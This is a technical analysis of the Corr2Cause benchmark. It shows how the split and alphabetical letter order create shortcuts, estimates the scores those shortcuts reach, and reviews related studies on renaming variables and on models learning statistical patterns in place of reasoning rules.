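The published counts show that Jin and colleagues did not draw the test items one by one at random, so the overlap between test and training premises inferred in the previous section rests on a false assumption.

The number of duplicates is the first sign that the test items were not drawn individually at random. The test set in version 1 contains 1,084 complete pairs of duplicate claims. Random drawing would usually separate the two copies of a claim, leaving only about 60 complete pairs.

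The counts by relation are also too regular for a random draw. The test set has 375 claims for each of the first four relations and 373 for each of the last two. This difference would arise if the program went through each premise's pairs of variables, listed the six relations for each pair in a fixed order, and kept the first 1,000 claims for five variables and the first 1,000 for six. Each group of 1,000 would contain 166 complete sets of six and four claims left over, so the first four relations would each end up with two more claims than the last two.

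The size of the version 2 test set settles the matter. If the test set is the start of such a list for each number of variables, it has this composition:

| Variables | Items per premise (version 1) | Test items (version 1) | Premises, including incomplete ones | Distinct claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 36 | 90 | 3 | 48 |
| 4 | 72 | 144 | 2 | 72 |
| 5 | 120 | 1,000 | 9 | 514 |
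| 6 | 180 | 1,000 | 6 | 522 |
| Total | | 2,246 | 21 | 1,162 |

For example, the 1,000 six-variable items cover five complete premises, with 90 distinct claims each, and the first 100 items of a sixth, which contain another 72. The total of 1,162 is exactly the size of the version 2 test set. If the development items come next in the list, followed by the training items, the paper's rules for removing duplicates leave 1,076 and 205,734 items, which also match the version 2 sizes exactly. The random step must have shuffled the premises, not the items. A public copy of the three-label data has the same layout, with the premises shuffled and the claims about each premise in order.

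The test set contains only 21 premises, none of which occur in the training set. The rest of the sixth six-variable premise went to the development set. The models therefore can't have reached F1 scores near 95 by memorizing answers about the test premises. The test premises also shouldn't be renamed copies of training premises, since the program was meant to keep only one premise per equivalence class, regardless of which letters name the variables.

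The training set contains premises similar to those in the test set. It includes all but about a dozen of the 2,207 six-variable premises, so a test premise will often differ by only a single edge from premises in training. Five-variable systems also reappear as six-variable systems with an extra, unconnected variable. A model could do fairly well by repeating the answer that was correct for the most similar training premise, though nobody has published a measurement of how well.

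The small number of premises also makes the scores less precise than they would be with 2,246 independent items. Nearly half of the test items depend on six premises, so an error in interpreting one premise could lead to wrong answers on many related claims. The reworded and renamed tests use the same 21 premises as the original, so the small number of premises doesn't bias the comparison between them.

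The duplicates in version 1 did little harm, because the two copies of a claim nearly always fell in the same part of the data. Only 78 test items had a copy in the development set, and none had one in the training set. This holds only for the original split. TensorFlow's *Corr2cause*, a ready-made version of the dataset for the TensorFlow software library, supplies version 1 by default. Shuffling those items and splitting them again would put the answers to most of the new test questions in the training set, a third of them in identical words.

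### The order of the letters

In every graph that Jin and colleagues' program drew, all the arrows run forward through the alphabet. To prevent cycles, the program put the variables in a fixed order and only drew arrows from earlier variables to later ones. It also named the variables in that order, starting with A. The fixed order alone doesn't exclude any type of graph, because the variables of any acyclic graph can be ordered this way.

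A claim is valid only if it is true in every graph in the equivalence class, including the one the program drew. In that graph, no later letter causes an earlier one. So "C directly causes A" is invalid whatever the premise, even though the class usually also contains graphs with arrows from later letters to earlier ones.

The same reasoning rules out other claims:

- A common effect must come after both of its causes, so no claim of a common effect is valid if it names the last variable.
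- A common cause must come before both of its effects, so no claim of a common cause is valid if it names A.
- An indirect cause needs a variable in between, so A can't be an indirect cause of B, or B of C.

Jin and colleagues don't mention this pattern, but the available examples fit it. The five-variable test item described earlier has six arrows: A → C, B → C, A → D, C → D, A → E and B → E. All six run forward. If the program had assigned the letters at random, all six arrows would run forward in only 6 of the 120 possible arrangements.

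A sample of eight premises from the public three-label copy shows the same pattern. In it, 16 distinct claims that one variable causes another are labeled valid, and all 16 run forward. The copy's labels are not fully reliable, however. In one of the eight premises, A and B are independent and each has an edge to C, so both must cause C, but the copy labels "A directly affects C" as undetermined. The main data's four-variable problems can't contain many such errors, because they have exactly the right number of valid claims.

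Letter order casts further doubt on the phrase ranking. "F causes something else" can never be valid, since F is always the last variable, while "A causes something else" sometimes is. The F phrase should therefore be the better sign of an invalid claim, but only the A phrase is in the top ten. Perhaps the calculation dropped phrases that never occur with a valid claim, because their PMI with "valid" would be minus infinity.

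The composition of the test set makes it possible to count how many claims letter order rules out.

| Type of claim | Test items | Valid | Valid share (%) | Items that letter order leaves open | Valid share of those (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | 750 | 123 | 16.4 | 375 | 32.8 |
| Indirect cause | 750 | 61 | 8.1 | 229 | 26.6 |
| Common effect | 373 | 121 | 32.4 | 232 | 52.2 |
| Common cause | 373 | 37 | 9.9 | 221 | 16.7 |
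| All | 2,246 | 342 | 15.2 | 1,057 | 32.4 |

Letter order alone is enough to identify 1,189 of the 2,246 claims (53%) as invalid. A model can reject these claims using only the letters in each claim and the number of variables, without any information about correlations or independences.

Of the common-effect claims that don't name the last variable, 52% are valid. Answering "yes" to those and "no" to everything else gives an F1 of about 42, compared with 34 for accepting every common-effect claim. This rule doesn't use any correlations or independences, yet it scores well above any model without fine-tuning in 2023.

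### Combining letter order with the premise

Letter order becomes much more useful when combined with a little information from the premise. If no sentence in the premise states that two variables are independent, an edge must join them, so finding the edges only requires checking whether such a sentence is present. Working out which way the arrows point is the difficult part, and a model can use letter order instead.

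One rule for claims of direct cause is to answer "yes" if no sentence describes the two variables as independent and the supposed cause comes first in the alphabet. This rule never misses a valid claim, because a valid direct cause must have an edge to its effect and its letter must come first.

The rule does accept some invalid claims, and the published averages give an estimate of how many. The six-variable graphs have 8.77 edges on average. There are 15 pairs of variables and so 30 possible claims of direct cause, and the rule accepts one claim per edge, or about 29% of them. The share is much the same for four and five variables. Applied to the 750 direct-cause claims in the test set, this means about 219 "yes" answers, which include all 123 valid claims:

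precision = 123 / 219 = 56%

recall = 123 / 123 = 100%

F1 = 2 × 123 / (123 + 219) = 72%.

The precision is an estimate, since the 21 test premises may have somewhat more or fewer edges than average. For the four-variable systems, the result is exact. The 20 classes have 66 edges in total, and 30 of the 66 claims the rule accepts are valid, for an F1 of 62.5. With three variables, the rule accepts eight claims, two of which are valid.

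The rule makes mistakes only when an edge is real but the independences do not determine its direction. In the system of A, C and D from the first section, it accepts "A directly causes C" and "C directly causes D", although neither claim is valid.

Adding this rule to the one for common effects gives an overall F1 of about 61 on the original test set. The table shows what each additional cue contributes.

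| Claims answered with "yes" | F1 on the original test |
|---|---|
| All claims | 26.4 |
| All claims of a common effect | 33.8 |
| Claims of a common effect that don't name the last variable | 42.2 |
| The same, plus direct causes accepted by the rule above | about 61 |

The same idea applies to all six relations. A model that found the edges and pointed each one from the earlier letter to the later one would recover the graph the program generated. It could then check every claim against that graph, without identifying colliders or using Meek's rules, and would never miss a valid claim. This is a shortcut because it works only if the letters follow the order of the arrows.

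The letter-order rule would still fall well short of the best fine-tuned models. On the original test, RoBERTa-Large MNLI wrongly accepted only 6 claims of direct cause, while the rule would wrongly accept about 96. Letter order can make the task easier, but to reject the other 90 or so, the model must also have used other information from the premise, such as the independences between other pairs of variables.

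The reworded test set preserves this cue because the letters stay the same, but the renamed test set reverses it. After A, B and C become Z, Y and X, every valid claim of direct cause names its variables in reverse alphabetical order, as in "Z directly causes X". The rule for direct causes would then accept about 219 claims, all invalid, and its F1 would fall from 72 to zero.

That is only true if the model goes by the alphabet. It could also go by the order in which the premise mentions the variables, which carries the same information. The first sentence lists the variables from first to last, and each later sentence about a pair names the earlier variable first. Renaming turns "A correlates with C" into "Z correlates with X", but the variable listed earlier is still the only one of the two that can be the cause. A model that relied on order of mention could still use the shortcut on the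 renamed test, provided it could read the new letters. Breaking both forms of the cue would require shuffling the variables within each item before writing the premise, and neither altered test set does that.

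## What the failures reveal about the cues models use

Letter order is a strong cue, but its presence in the data doesn't mean the fine-tuned models use it. Scores fell on the two tests that Jin and colleagues designed to break any reliance on cues, but this doesn't prove that the models relied on them. A model could carry out the PC algorithm correctly on familiar text and still fail on a variable named Z because no variable in training had that name.

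Several explanations therefore compete, and the published scores count against some of them. The two tests change different things:

| Feature of the item | Rewording test | Renaming test |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the hypothesis | Changed | Same, apart from the letters |
| Text of the premise | Same | New letters throughout |
| Letters | A to F | U to Z, unseen in fine-tuning |
| Alphabetical order of cause and effect | Same | Reversed |
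| Order in which the premise mentions the variables | Same | Same |
| Number and order of the premise's sentences | Same | Same |

No single explanation fits all seventeen models. Fifteen of them did worse after renaming than after rewording, but the two RoBERTa models with MNLI training did better.

### Why rewording lowers the scores

The phrases that Jin and colleagues counted, such as "a cause for", probably don't explain the failures. A model that could no longer rely on them might accept claims about indirect causes a little too often, but the type of claim was too weak a cue to account for most of a score near 95.

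It seems more likely that the models learned the six templates as fixed codes. The training set has hundreds of thousands of claims but only six sentence patterns, so a model only has to tell the six apart. Nothing in training rewards it for retaining the similarity in meaning between "directly causes" and "directly affects". This would also fit the result that, of the fourteen models compared earlier, the four that scored above 92 on the original items scored lowest after rewording. They may have adapted most closely to the exact templates. Some of the meaning must have carried over, though, since all seventeen models still scored above 50.

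If this is right, the rewording test reveals little about how a model uses the premise. A model that had worked out the whole causal graph and one that had guessed it from letter order would both give wrong answers if they couldn't tell which relation the reworded claim was about.

Another possibility is that the reworded claims don't mean quite the same as the originals, and the models correctly answered the reworded versions. One paraphrase omits the words "but not a direct one", and two others are broader than the original claims. Jin and colleagues define a common cause as a parent of both variables and a common effect as a child of both, so indirect causes don't count. In ordinary English, the paraphrases "Some variable(s) cause(s) both A and B" and "A and B together cause some other variable(s)" cover indirect causes too.

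In the four-variable system used earlier to explain the PC algorithm, A → C ← B with C → D, the plain-English meaning of a hypothesis can differ from its official definition. The claim that some variable causes both C and D is true in plain English, because A causes C and, through C, also causes D, but it is officially false because A is not a parent of D. Likewise, A and C arguably both cause D, and so do B and C, but neither pair has a common child. Read literally, the reworded hypotheses give this system nine valid claims instead of six.

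The original templates are loose in the same way, since "common cause" can also include indirect causes. But they contain the technical terms "confounder" and "collider", and a model learns from the training labels how narrowly to interpret them. A model that reads the paraphrases as ordinary English would answer "yes" too often.

The earlier counts limit how much this could matter. Even on a literal reading, letter order rules out all but 221 common-cause claims and 232 common-effect claims. Of these, 37 and 121 are officially valid, so at most 184 + 111 = 295 could change from "no" to "yes". Adding the 120 or so claims about indirect causes that might mislead a literal reader gives about 415.

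Suppose RoBERTa-Large MNLI accepted all 415 and otherwise answered as it did on the original test, with 333 valid items found and 28 wrong "yes" answers. Its F1 would be

2 × 333 / (342 + 333 + 28 + 415) = 59.6%.

Its actual score was 55.45, so loose paraphrases can't explain the whole drop, even on this extreme assumption. The same calculation gives the same result for LLaMA2-7B and GPT2-Large. It doesn't rule out loose paraphrases as the sole cause for models that scored in the sixties, but Qwen3.5-27B's score barely changed in Sun and colleagues' experiments, which counts against the explanation for those models too.

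### Why renaming lowers the scores

Renaming reverses the variables' alphabetical order, so a model that accepted "X causes Y" only when X came before Y in the alphabet would reject all 184 valid claims that one variable directly or indirectly causes another. Even if it judged every claim about common causes and common effects correctly, it would find only 158 of the 342 valid items, for an F1 of at most 63.2.

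RoBERTa-Large MNLI scored 67.87 but still found 86 of the 123 valid direct causes (70%) and wrongly accepted only 23 invalid ones. The simple letter-order rule would have found none, so alphabetical order can't be this model's main rule for direct causes.

The other sixteen models all have overall F1 scores below 63.2, so they could have relied strictly on alphabetical order. RoBERTa-Base MNLI, at 62.83, probably didn't, because it would have had to judge nearly all the remaining claims correctly. Strict reliance is a real possibility for weaker models such as GPT2-Large, which scored 31.99. A breakdown by relation would help identify which models did this, but Jin and colleagues published one only for their best model.

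The result is not evidence against models using order of mention, because renaming the variables preserves that order. A model that misread some of the premises might score RoBERTa-Large MNLI's 70% whether it drew arrows from variables listed earlier to those listed later or actually inferred their directions from colliders.

None of the test premises occur in training, so the models can't have memorised the answers. They could still have relied on similar training premises. This would explain why renaming usually does more harm than rewording, since no training premise contains the new letters. But RoBERTa-Large MNLI found 207 valid items after renaming, which a model that only matched strings of text couldn't do. To find them, a model would need to recognise that two premises have a similar pattern of independences under different names, which is a step towards handling the problem abstractly.

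The new letters could lower the scores even if alphabetical order had no effect. U to Z appear many times in pretraining data, but fine-tuning only trained the model to handle A to F. Whether networks can learn to treat such symbols as interchangeable is partly a theoretical question, and the renaming test can't settle it for these models because it changes the letters and reverses their order at the same time.

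Statisticians have met a similar problem with the common practice of measuring how much a model relies on an input by shuffling that input's values across the data and seeing how much worse the predictions become. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows in simulations that this can mislead when the inputs are correlated and the model is flexible. Shuffling creates combinations that never occurred in training, and the model's errors on them may reflect poor extrapolation instead of reliance on the shuffled input. Renaming is an extreme case, because the first variable is always A in training and always Z in the renamed test. The remedy in the paper's subtitle, "at least One More Model", would here mean training another model on data without the letter-order cue.

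The last possibility is the general shift towards "no" mentioned earlier. A classifier usually gives each claim a score and answers "yes" if the score is above a threshold, so unfamiliar text could cause this shift by lowering all the scores a little.

A stricter threshold can't be the whole explanation for RoBERTa-Large MNLI, because it would reduce both correct and incorrect "yes" answers. After renaming, the model's correct "yes" answers fell from 333 to 207, but its incorrect ones rose from 28 to 61, so it had become worse at telling valid claims from invalid ones.

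If we assume that the scores of valid and invalid claims follow two bell curves of equal width, the best threshold for the renamed test would raise the model's F1 only from 68 to about 70.

For claims about indirect causes, by contrast, the model's wrong "yes" answers fell from four to two while the number of valid claims it found fell steeply, which does look like a shift towards "no". On the same assumption, a better threshold would raise the F1 for these claims from 38 to about 60, but this estimate is very rough because it depends on two wrong answers. Perhaps, when the model is unsure about the letters, it relies on the phrases in these templates, which are usually paired with "no". But claims about a common cause are almost as rarely valid, at 9.9%, and the model still found 68% of the valid ones.

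The model found between 67% and 71% of the valid claims for each of the four relations other than indirect cause. A claim of direct cause depends on one arrow, while a claim about a common cause or effect depends on two. If the model missed 30% of the arrows independently of one another, it should have found about half of the valid claims that need two (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%). The similar figures would make more sense if it read some premises correctly and misread others as a whole. With only 21 premises in the test, a few misread ones could produce most of the drop. However, some pairs of variables have several common causes or effects, which would make claims about them easier to get right.

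### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The most useful experiments would change the letters and their order separately. One would replace A to F with U to Z in the same order, so that A becomes U and B becomes V. Another would shuffle the familiar letters A to F within each item. The experimenter could then either leave the sentences in their old order or rewrite the premise so that it again lists the variables alphabetically.

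| Change to the test items | Letters | Letters follow the arrows | Order of mention follows the arrows | A large drop would point to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published renaming | Unfamiliar | Reversed | Yes | Unfamiliar letters or alphabetical order |
| A–F become U–Z in order | Unfamiliar | Yes | Yes | Unfamiliar letters |
| Shuffle A–F, keep sentence order | Familiar | No | Yes | Alphabetical order |
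| Shuffle A–F, rewrite premise alphabetically | Familiar | No | No | Either kind of order |

None of these changes affects the correct answers. Good performance on the last test would greatly strengthen the case that a model had learned something like the intended inference. If it did well on the third test but badly on the last, it would probably be relying on order of mention.

The letters in a six-variable item can be arranged in 720 ways, so one could also measure how often a model gives the same answer to every version of a claim. This would be a better measure than a single score because it would show whether the model's answers depend on the variable names.

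Simple rules that ignore the independences reach an F1 of about 42, so a hypothesis-only baseline that scored well above that would mean that the hypotheses contain a further cue. The baseline would show only that the cue is available, not whether a model trained on complete items uses the premise. To test that, one could swap premises between test items with the same number of variables and count how many answers change.

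The original split already holds out whole premises, apparently by accident. A stricter test would remove from training every premise that differs from a test premise by only one edge. Another would hold out all systems of a given size. Jin and colleagues did this for two and three variables, but at most six of those 102 test items can be valid, too few to show much, because only one of the seven premises of those sizes has any valid claims.

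As of December 2026, no one appears to have published results from the order-preserving renaming, either form of shuffling or the hypothesis-only baseline for fine-tuned Corr2Cause models. These tests would take little compute, since RoBERTa-Large is small by current standards. Those that need no new training would only require running the original models on a few thousand changed questions.

Removing one cue from a dataset can leave another in place. The newer dataset *CausalFlip* (2026) arranges its causal questions so that a model relying on similarity of meaning should tend to answer wrongly. *CausalFlip* found that models might still exploit phrase patterns associated with the right answer, so it words the questions in two forms, one asking whether an increase in X will cause Y and the other stating the claim for the model to judge. Shuffling the letters in Corr2Cause would likewise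 leave the number of independence sentences and other features of the premise unchanged, and models might use those instead.

### Testing for use of a cue by removing it from training

*When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (Xin, 2026) distinguishes whether a cue is present from whether a model uses it, and does so more directly than the Corr2Cause experiments. It studies GooseReason-0.7M, a set of about 700,000 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, code and science. Each question hides a passage from a real document. The correct option is the original passage, and a language model wrote all the wrong ones. A model trained on these questions could therefore learn to pick the option that reads like human writing.

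Xin first tested whether surface features reveal the difference. A classifier received five statistics about each option, such as the share of rare words and the variation in sentence length, but no information about its meaning. Its AUROC was 0.562. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random real passage above a random synthetic one, so 0.5 is chance. For code, the AUROC was 0.416, because the wrong options were copies of the correct code with one small change.

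The second stage tested whether a model would use the difference. Xin trained two copies of Qwen3-1.7B by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for choosing the correct letter. One copy trained on the original questions, and the other on a version in which a language model had rewritten every option so that the difference in origin no longer showed. (For code, the rewriting changed only names and formatting.) Both copies then took a test with rewritten options, and a second version of the test that restored one wrong option to its original form. If training on the original questions had taught the first copy to use the cue, it should have lost more accuracy than the other copy on the second version.

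It lost 2.1 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for the control. Xin concludes that the cue was detectable but the model didn't use it.

The result is weak evidence even for GooseReason. Training lasted only 60 steps, with one run for each version of the data. The first model answered 28.3% of the original test questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, so it had learned very little. The two drops in accuracy differ by about five questions out of 900.

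There is even less reason to expect the same outcome for Corr2Cause. Letter order is a far stronger cue than the statistics that Xin measured, since it is enough to identify 53% of the test claims as invalid with certainty. The BERT and RoBERTa models also had around half a million weight updates to learn it. The design does carry over, though. One could fine-tune one model on the original Corr2Cause data and another on the same items with shuffled letters and a rewritten premise, then test both models on both kinds of item. If the second model did nearly as well on shuffled items as the first did on the originals, letter order would be unnecessary for a high score. If it did much worse, the first model's score of 95 would probably depend heavily on letter order.

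### Replacing meaningful names

Two other papers from 2026 study a different kind of renaming, which replaces meaningful names. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced words such as "smoking" and "cancer" with placeholders such as X1 and X2 in three sets of causal questions. They tested fourteen instruction-tuned models without training them further on causal questions.

The main source is CLadder, a set of yes/no questions that give probabilities and ask, for example, whether one thing makes another more likely. On questions about the effects of interventions, the average accuracy of five smaller models fell from 61.8% to 54.2%. Nine larger models, with 70 billion to about a trillion parameters, lost 6.7 points on average. The smaller models lost no accuracy on questions about plain probabilities. The loss was largest on topics where the models have strong priors, such as vaccines (21.3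 points) and smoking (12.1 points).

The losses were much larger on CRASS and e-CARE, which test common sense about causes and about what might have happened otherwise. The nine larger models lost about 30 points on CRASS and about 18 on e-CARE. But on these two tests Yu and Zhou replaced every noun, and a question that depends on common sense may have no answer without its original nouns. These results show that the models use the meaning of the words, as they should on such questions.

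The CLadder results are also in doubt, because in two of the three examples that Yu and Zhou print, the renamed question no longer matches its premise. One question originally asked about the chance of freckles, but after renaming, freckles are X3 in the premise and the question asks about X2, which stands for "treatment". In the other, the premise still mentions people who "drink coffee", while the question asks about "X2 coffee". Some of the measured loss may therefore come from defective questions.

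Yu and Zhou also ran a control on the part of CLadder that uses invented words as names. Replacing those words with placeholders made no difference on average, which they take as evidence that the accuracy loss comes from the meaning of ordinary names. That may be right, but the control can't establish it, because accuracy with invented names had little room to fall. On intervention questions with those names, Qwen2.5-7B answered "no" every time, Mistral-7B answered "yes" 92% of the time, and the other three models were close to chance.

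The names in Corr2Cause have no everyday meaning, so changing A to Z can't deprive the fine-tuned models of knowledge about smoking or vaccines. Any association between a letter and an answer must come mainly from fine-tuning, which Yu and Zhou explicitly leave out of their study. *Caliper* does support using paired questions, and its defects show that the renamed text needs checking, which is much easier when every name is a single letter.

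### Whether the information survives renaming

*Vernier* (Yu, 2026) fine-tuned models on CLadder questions, which *Caliper* had not done. Its experiments are the closest available parallel to those on Corr2Cause. They examined whether a model that fails on placeholders has lost the information it needs or still has it but misreads it.

The training set had 1,500 questions, and the test had 200 others. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B under three conditions.

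| Training | Original names (%) | Placeholders (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 54.5 | 8.0 |
| Original names only | 85.0 | 75.5 | 9.5 |
| Both versions of each question | 88.5 | 87.5 | 1.0 |

Training on the original names alone left the accuracy gap between original names and placeholders in place, but it raised accuracy on placeholders by 21 points. Most of what the model learned therefore transferred to names not used in training. Training on both versions closed the gap almost completely. However, the starting gap of 8 points is doubtful. It was only 1.9 points on a larger test of 1,000 questions, and Yu could not distinguish it from zero for any of the four untrained models tested.

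Yu used a *probe*, a simple classifier applied to a network's internal activity, to predict which group of variable names the original question had used. Yu trained the probe on questions with their original names and then applied it to the placeholder versions. Its accuracy on placeholders rose from 48.0% to 69.5% after the model had trained on both versions with a penalty for answering them differently. Yu concludes that the placeholder version still carries the content of the story.

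But a probe for the group of names does not test for the answer to the question, and it might recognise the story from other words that renaming leaves in place, such as "ringing" in a question about an alarm. Even a probe for the answer would not show that the model's output depends on what the probe reads. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of a small network that solves puzzles, found that the network's output did not necessarily depend on information a probe could read.

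Yu therefore added an *activation patching* experiment. While an untrained Qwen2.5-7B processed the placeholder version of a question, Yu replaced its internal state at the last word, about four-fifths of the way through the network, with the state from the original version. The model's answer then matched its answer to the original version in 97% of cases, and accuracy rose from 53.5% to 60.5%. When the state came from a randomly chosen question instead, the answers matched in only 68.5% of cases.

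This shows that the state at that point largely determines the answer. It doesn't show that the placeholder version contained the information, because the patch brings it in from outside. In 93% of the random patches, the model gave the answer belonging to the question the state came from. So late in the network, Yu may have been copying a finished answer.

Yu also tested fixed corrections meant to convert placeholder states into original ones without further training. None closed the gap on the causal questions, and one widened it from 8.0 to 13.5 points. Yu thinks this is because the mismatch differs from question to question. The results are also compatible with some loss of information. Yu accepts that training may have adjusted the model's decision boundary, an explanation similar to the threshold explanation for Corr2Cause.

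Yu trained models with placeholders of the form X1, X2, then tested them with other names. Qwen2.5-7B did as well with names such as VAR_A and VAR_B as with the original names. Qwen2.5-14B scored 92.0% with the original names but only 77.5% with the VAR_A type, a larger gap than before training. It had almost no gap with "foo", "bar" and "baz". Training on two sets of names had made this model robust to some new names but not to others, so a Corr2Cause model that passed one renaming test might still fail another.

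The misreading explanation is plausible for RoBERTa-Large MNLI, which still finds most of the valid direct causes after renaming. One could test this explanation by training probes to read each edge and its direction from the model's internal state on original premises, then applying them to renamed ones. If the probes were still right where the model answered wrongly, the information would have survived the renaming. One would then have to change the edges encoded in the internal state and check that the answers changed too. No one appears to have published such an experiment on a fine-tuned Corr2Cause model.

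## Theory and small experiments on learning a rule or a statistical pattern

It is hard to tell from its behavior what a fine-tuned RoBERTa has learned, and the renaming test changes several things at once. Smaller problems give clearer results, because researchers control all the training data and can sometimes prove what a network is able to learn. Most of this work uses transformers, the type of network that Jin and colleagues fine-tuned. Applying it to Corr2Cause first requires deciding what would count as learning the procedure.

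### What would count as having learned the procedure

Even perfect accuracy on Corr2Cause wouldn't show that a model had learned a general procedure for inferring causation. The dataset has 2,376 premises and 207,972 distinct claims about them. A list with one "yes" or "no" per claim would take about 26 kilobytes, and a program could answer every claim correctly by looking it up. Covering every assignment of the six letters would take at most 720 versions of each six-variable premise, or about 1.6 million in total. The fine-tuned models can't have memorized the test answers, since no test premise occurs in training. But a lookup table and a general procedure can agree on every item in the dataset, so telling them apart requires testing other inputs or examining how the model reaches its answers.

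A model that had learned the procedure would give the same answer however the variables were named, the sentences ordered or the problem worded. This consistency is far from enough to show that a model has learned the procedure, because a model that always answers "no" is also consistent.

It would also be right about unfamiliar premises and larger systems. The PC algorithm works the same way for seven variables as for six, while a table built for six variables has no entries for seven. Larger systems are hard to test on the BERT and RoBERTa models because six-variable premises already nearly fill their input limit, and each additional variable roughly doubles the length. One could instead train on systems of up to five variables and test on six, but only 8,100 of the 205,734 training items in version 2 are that small.

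The most convincing evidence that a model has learned the rule would be internal states that represent the edges, colliders and arrow directions, and answers that change accordingly when someone alters those states. Their absence would be weaker evidence that it hasn't, since a correct method doesn't have to follow the steps of the PC algorithm.

### Statistical patterns that come with the logic

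Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, found near-perfect scores and steep drops in a much simpler kind of logic. Each problem consists of facts, if-then rules and a query. For example, if Alice is quiet, anyone quiet is kind, and anyone both kind and tall is famous, then we can infer that Alice is kind but not that she is famous. The adjectives are arbitrary labels, like the letters in Corr2Cause. A method called forward chaining solves every such problem. It starts with the facts, adds the conclusion of any rule whose conditions all hold, and repeats until nothing new follows.

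Zhang and colleagues set BERT's weights by hand to prove that it can do this. In their construction, the first layer reads the problem and the later layers each carry out one round of forward chaining. A BERT with n layers can solve any problem that needs up to n − 2 rounds. BERT-Base has 12 layers, enough for ten rounds. The problems need at most six, so if a trained BERT-Base fails on them, the reason isn't lack of capacity.

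Zhang and colleagues then trained BERT-Base in the usual way, on answers alone, using problems generated by two methods. The "rules first" method picks facts and rules at random and works out the answers. The "answers first" method decides which adjectives are true and then picks facts and rules that fit. Both can produce any problem of this kind, but with different probabilities. The table shows percent accuracy by the number of reasoning steps a problem needs.

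| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Answers first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

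Training on both kinds of problem didn't fix the failure. A small change to the answers-first method brought accuracy on the longest problems back down to 55%, close to chance.

Forward chaining works however the problems are generated, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. A partly learned step-by-step method should get worse as problems get longer, but in the fourth row of the table accuracy rises from 53% at two steps to 69% at six. That row therefore doesn't fit the milder reading allowed by the second row, in which BERT learned to chain two or three steps and guessed beyond that.

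The model could use the number of rules as a statistical cue. Among rules-first problems, the query is true about half the time when there are 38 rules and 92.7% of the time when there are 80. Adding a rule can make more conclusions provable but never fewer, so almost any natural way of generating problems will produce some association between the number of rules and the answer.

To find out whether BERT used this cue, Zhang and colleagues discarded problems until half of the queries were true at each number of rules up to 80. The model trained on the original data scored 88.3% on balanced six-step problems, compared with 95.5% on the original ones. A model trained on balanced data also scored 2.6 points lower on the balanced problems than on the originals, so part of the drop arose because the balanced problems are harder. The rest suggests that the first model relied on the number of rules.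 Training on balanced data raised accuracy on six-step answers-first problems from 57.3% to 68.1%, so removing the cue helped but left most of the gap.

Removing several cues at once quickly becomes expensive. Suppose a share p of the problems with some feature have the same answer. To end up with as many problems with that feature as before, but with the answers evenly split, one has to generate

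k = 0.5 / (1 − p)

times as many problems and throw most of them away. Of the rules-first problems with 15 facts, 90.8% have the same answer, so k is about 5.5. Among those whose rules also have a certain average length, the share is 97.5% and k is 20. If they also have exactly 58 rules, the share is 99.1% and k is about 56. These figures are only for one combination of values, and the costs for others can be higher. The approach also has a limit in principle, because the complete text of a problem determines its answer. Some features will always predict the answer, and what matters is whether a network learns them more easily than the procedure.

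The same is true of Corr2Cause. Shuffling the letters would easily remove the letter-order cue, but other cues follow from the mathematics. No hypothesis is valid if the premise contains no independences, because every pair of variables then shares an edge and the arrows could follow any order. No hypothesis is valid if all the variables are independent, either. Valid claims occur only between these extremes, so the number of independence sentences must carry some information about the answer.

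Corr2Cause has an advantage here because each six-variable premise comes with 90 distinct claims. Keeping equal numbers of valid and invalid claims about each premise would make features of the premise alone useless for predicting validity. But it wouldn't affect features that combine the premise with the claim, such as whether any sentence describes the claim's two variables as independent. Independence rules out a direct cause, and the correct procedure also checks for it.

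Both studies trained BERT models on answers alone, with problems written in fixed English phrases. For the test, Zhang and colleagues changed only the mix of problems, while Jin and colleagues changed only the wording or the variable names. The failure of Zhang and colleagues' models on simpler logic therefore makes it more plausible that the Corr2Cause models also rely on statistical patterns, but it doesn't explain why new variable letters would hurt their performance. The proof about BERT's capacity covers only forward chaining, so it doesn't apply to Corr2Cause.

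### How much the names have to vary

In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) prove a theorem about whether a transformer can handle names it never saw in training. They study problems that consist of a fixed pattern with blanks for the names. One example is a short program that sets one variable to 1 and another to −1, then prints one of them. The answer depends on which variable the program prints, not on the variables' names. In Corr2Cause, such a pattern would be a whole item, both premise and hypothesis, with blanks in place of the letters.

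For a certain type of transformer trained on n examples, the error on an item with new names is at most

C √(log(1/δ) / n) + C √(1/ρ)

with probability at least 1 − δ − e^(−cn), where C and c are constants that depend on the task. The first term shrinks as the number of examples grows. The second depends only on ρ, which measures the variety of names. To calculate ρ, take the name most likely to appear in an example of any one pattern and divide 1 by its probability of appearing.

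In Corr2Cause, the letter A appears in every item, so ρ is 1, the lowest possible value. The second term therefore stays at C however large the training set is. Shuffling the letters A to F within six-variable items would break the link between letters and arrows, but ρ would still be 1 because all six letters would appear in every item. If the program drew six names at random for each item from a list of m, ρ would be m/6. The second term would then fall to about half of C with the 26 letters of the alphabet, and to a tenth of C with 600 names. Boix-Adserà and colleagues used as many names as training examples in their own experiments.

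The proof is based on how similar two examples look to the network. If two examples share no names, their similarity depends only on their patterns. When names vary widely, most pairs of training examples share no names, so the trained network's output depends mainly on the pattern. An example with new names then looks about as similar to the training examples as a familiar example with the same pattern.

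This works only if the network can tell the patterns apart. Suppose the task is to recognise whether two symbols are the same. A fully connected network compares examples position by position. AA has no symbol in the same position as BB or BC, so the network treats AA as equally different from both. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that such networks fail on new symbols regardless of the amount of training data. A transformer's attention compares positions within an example, so it can detect that AA and BB each repeat a symbol.

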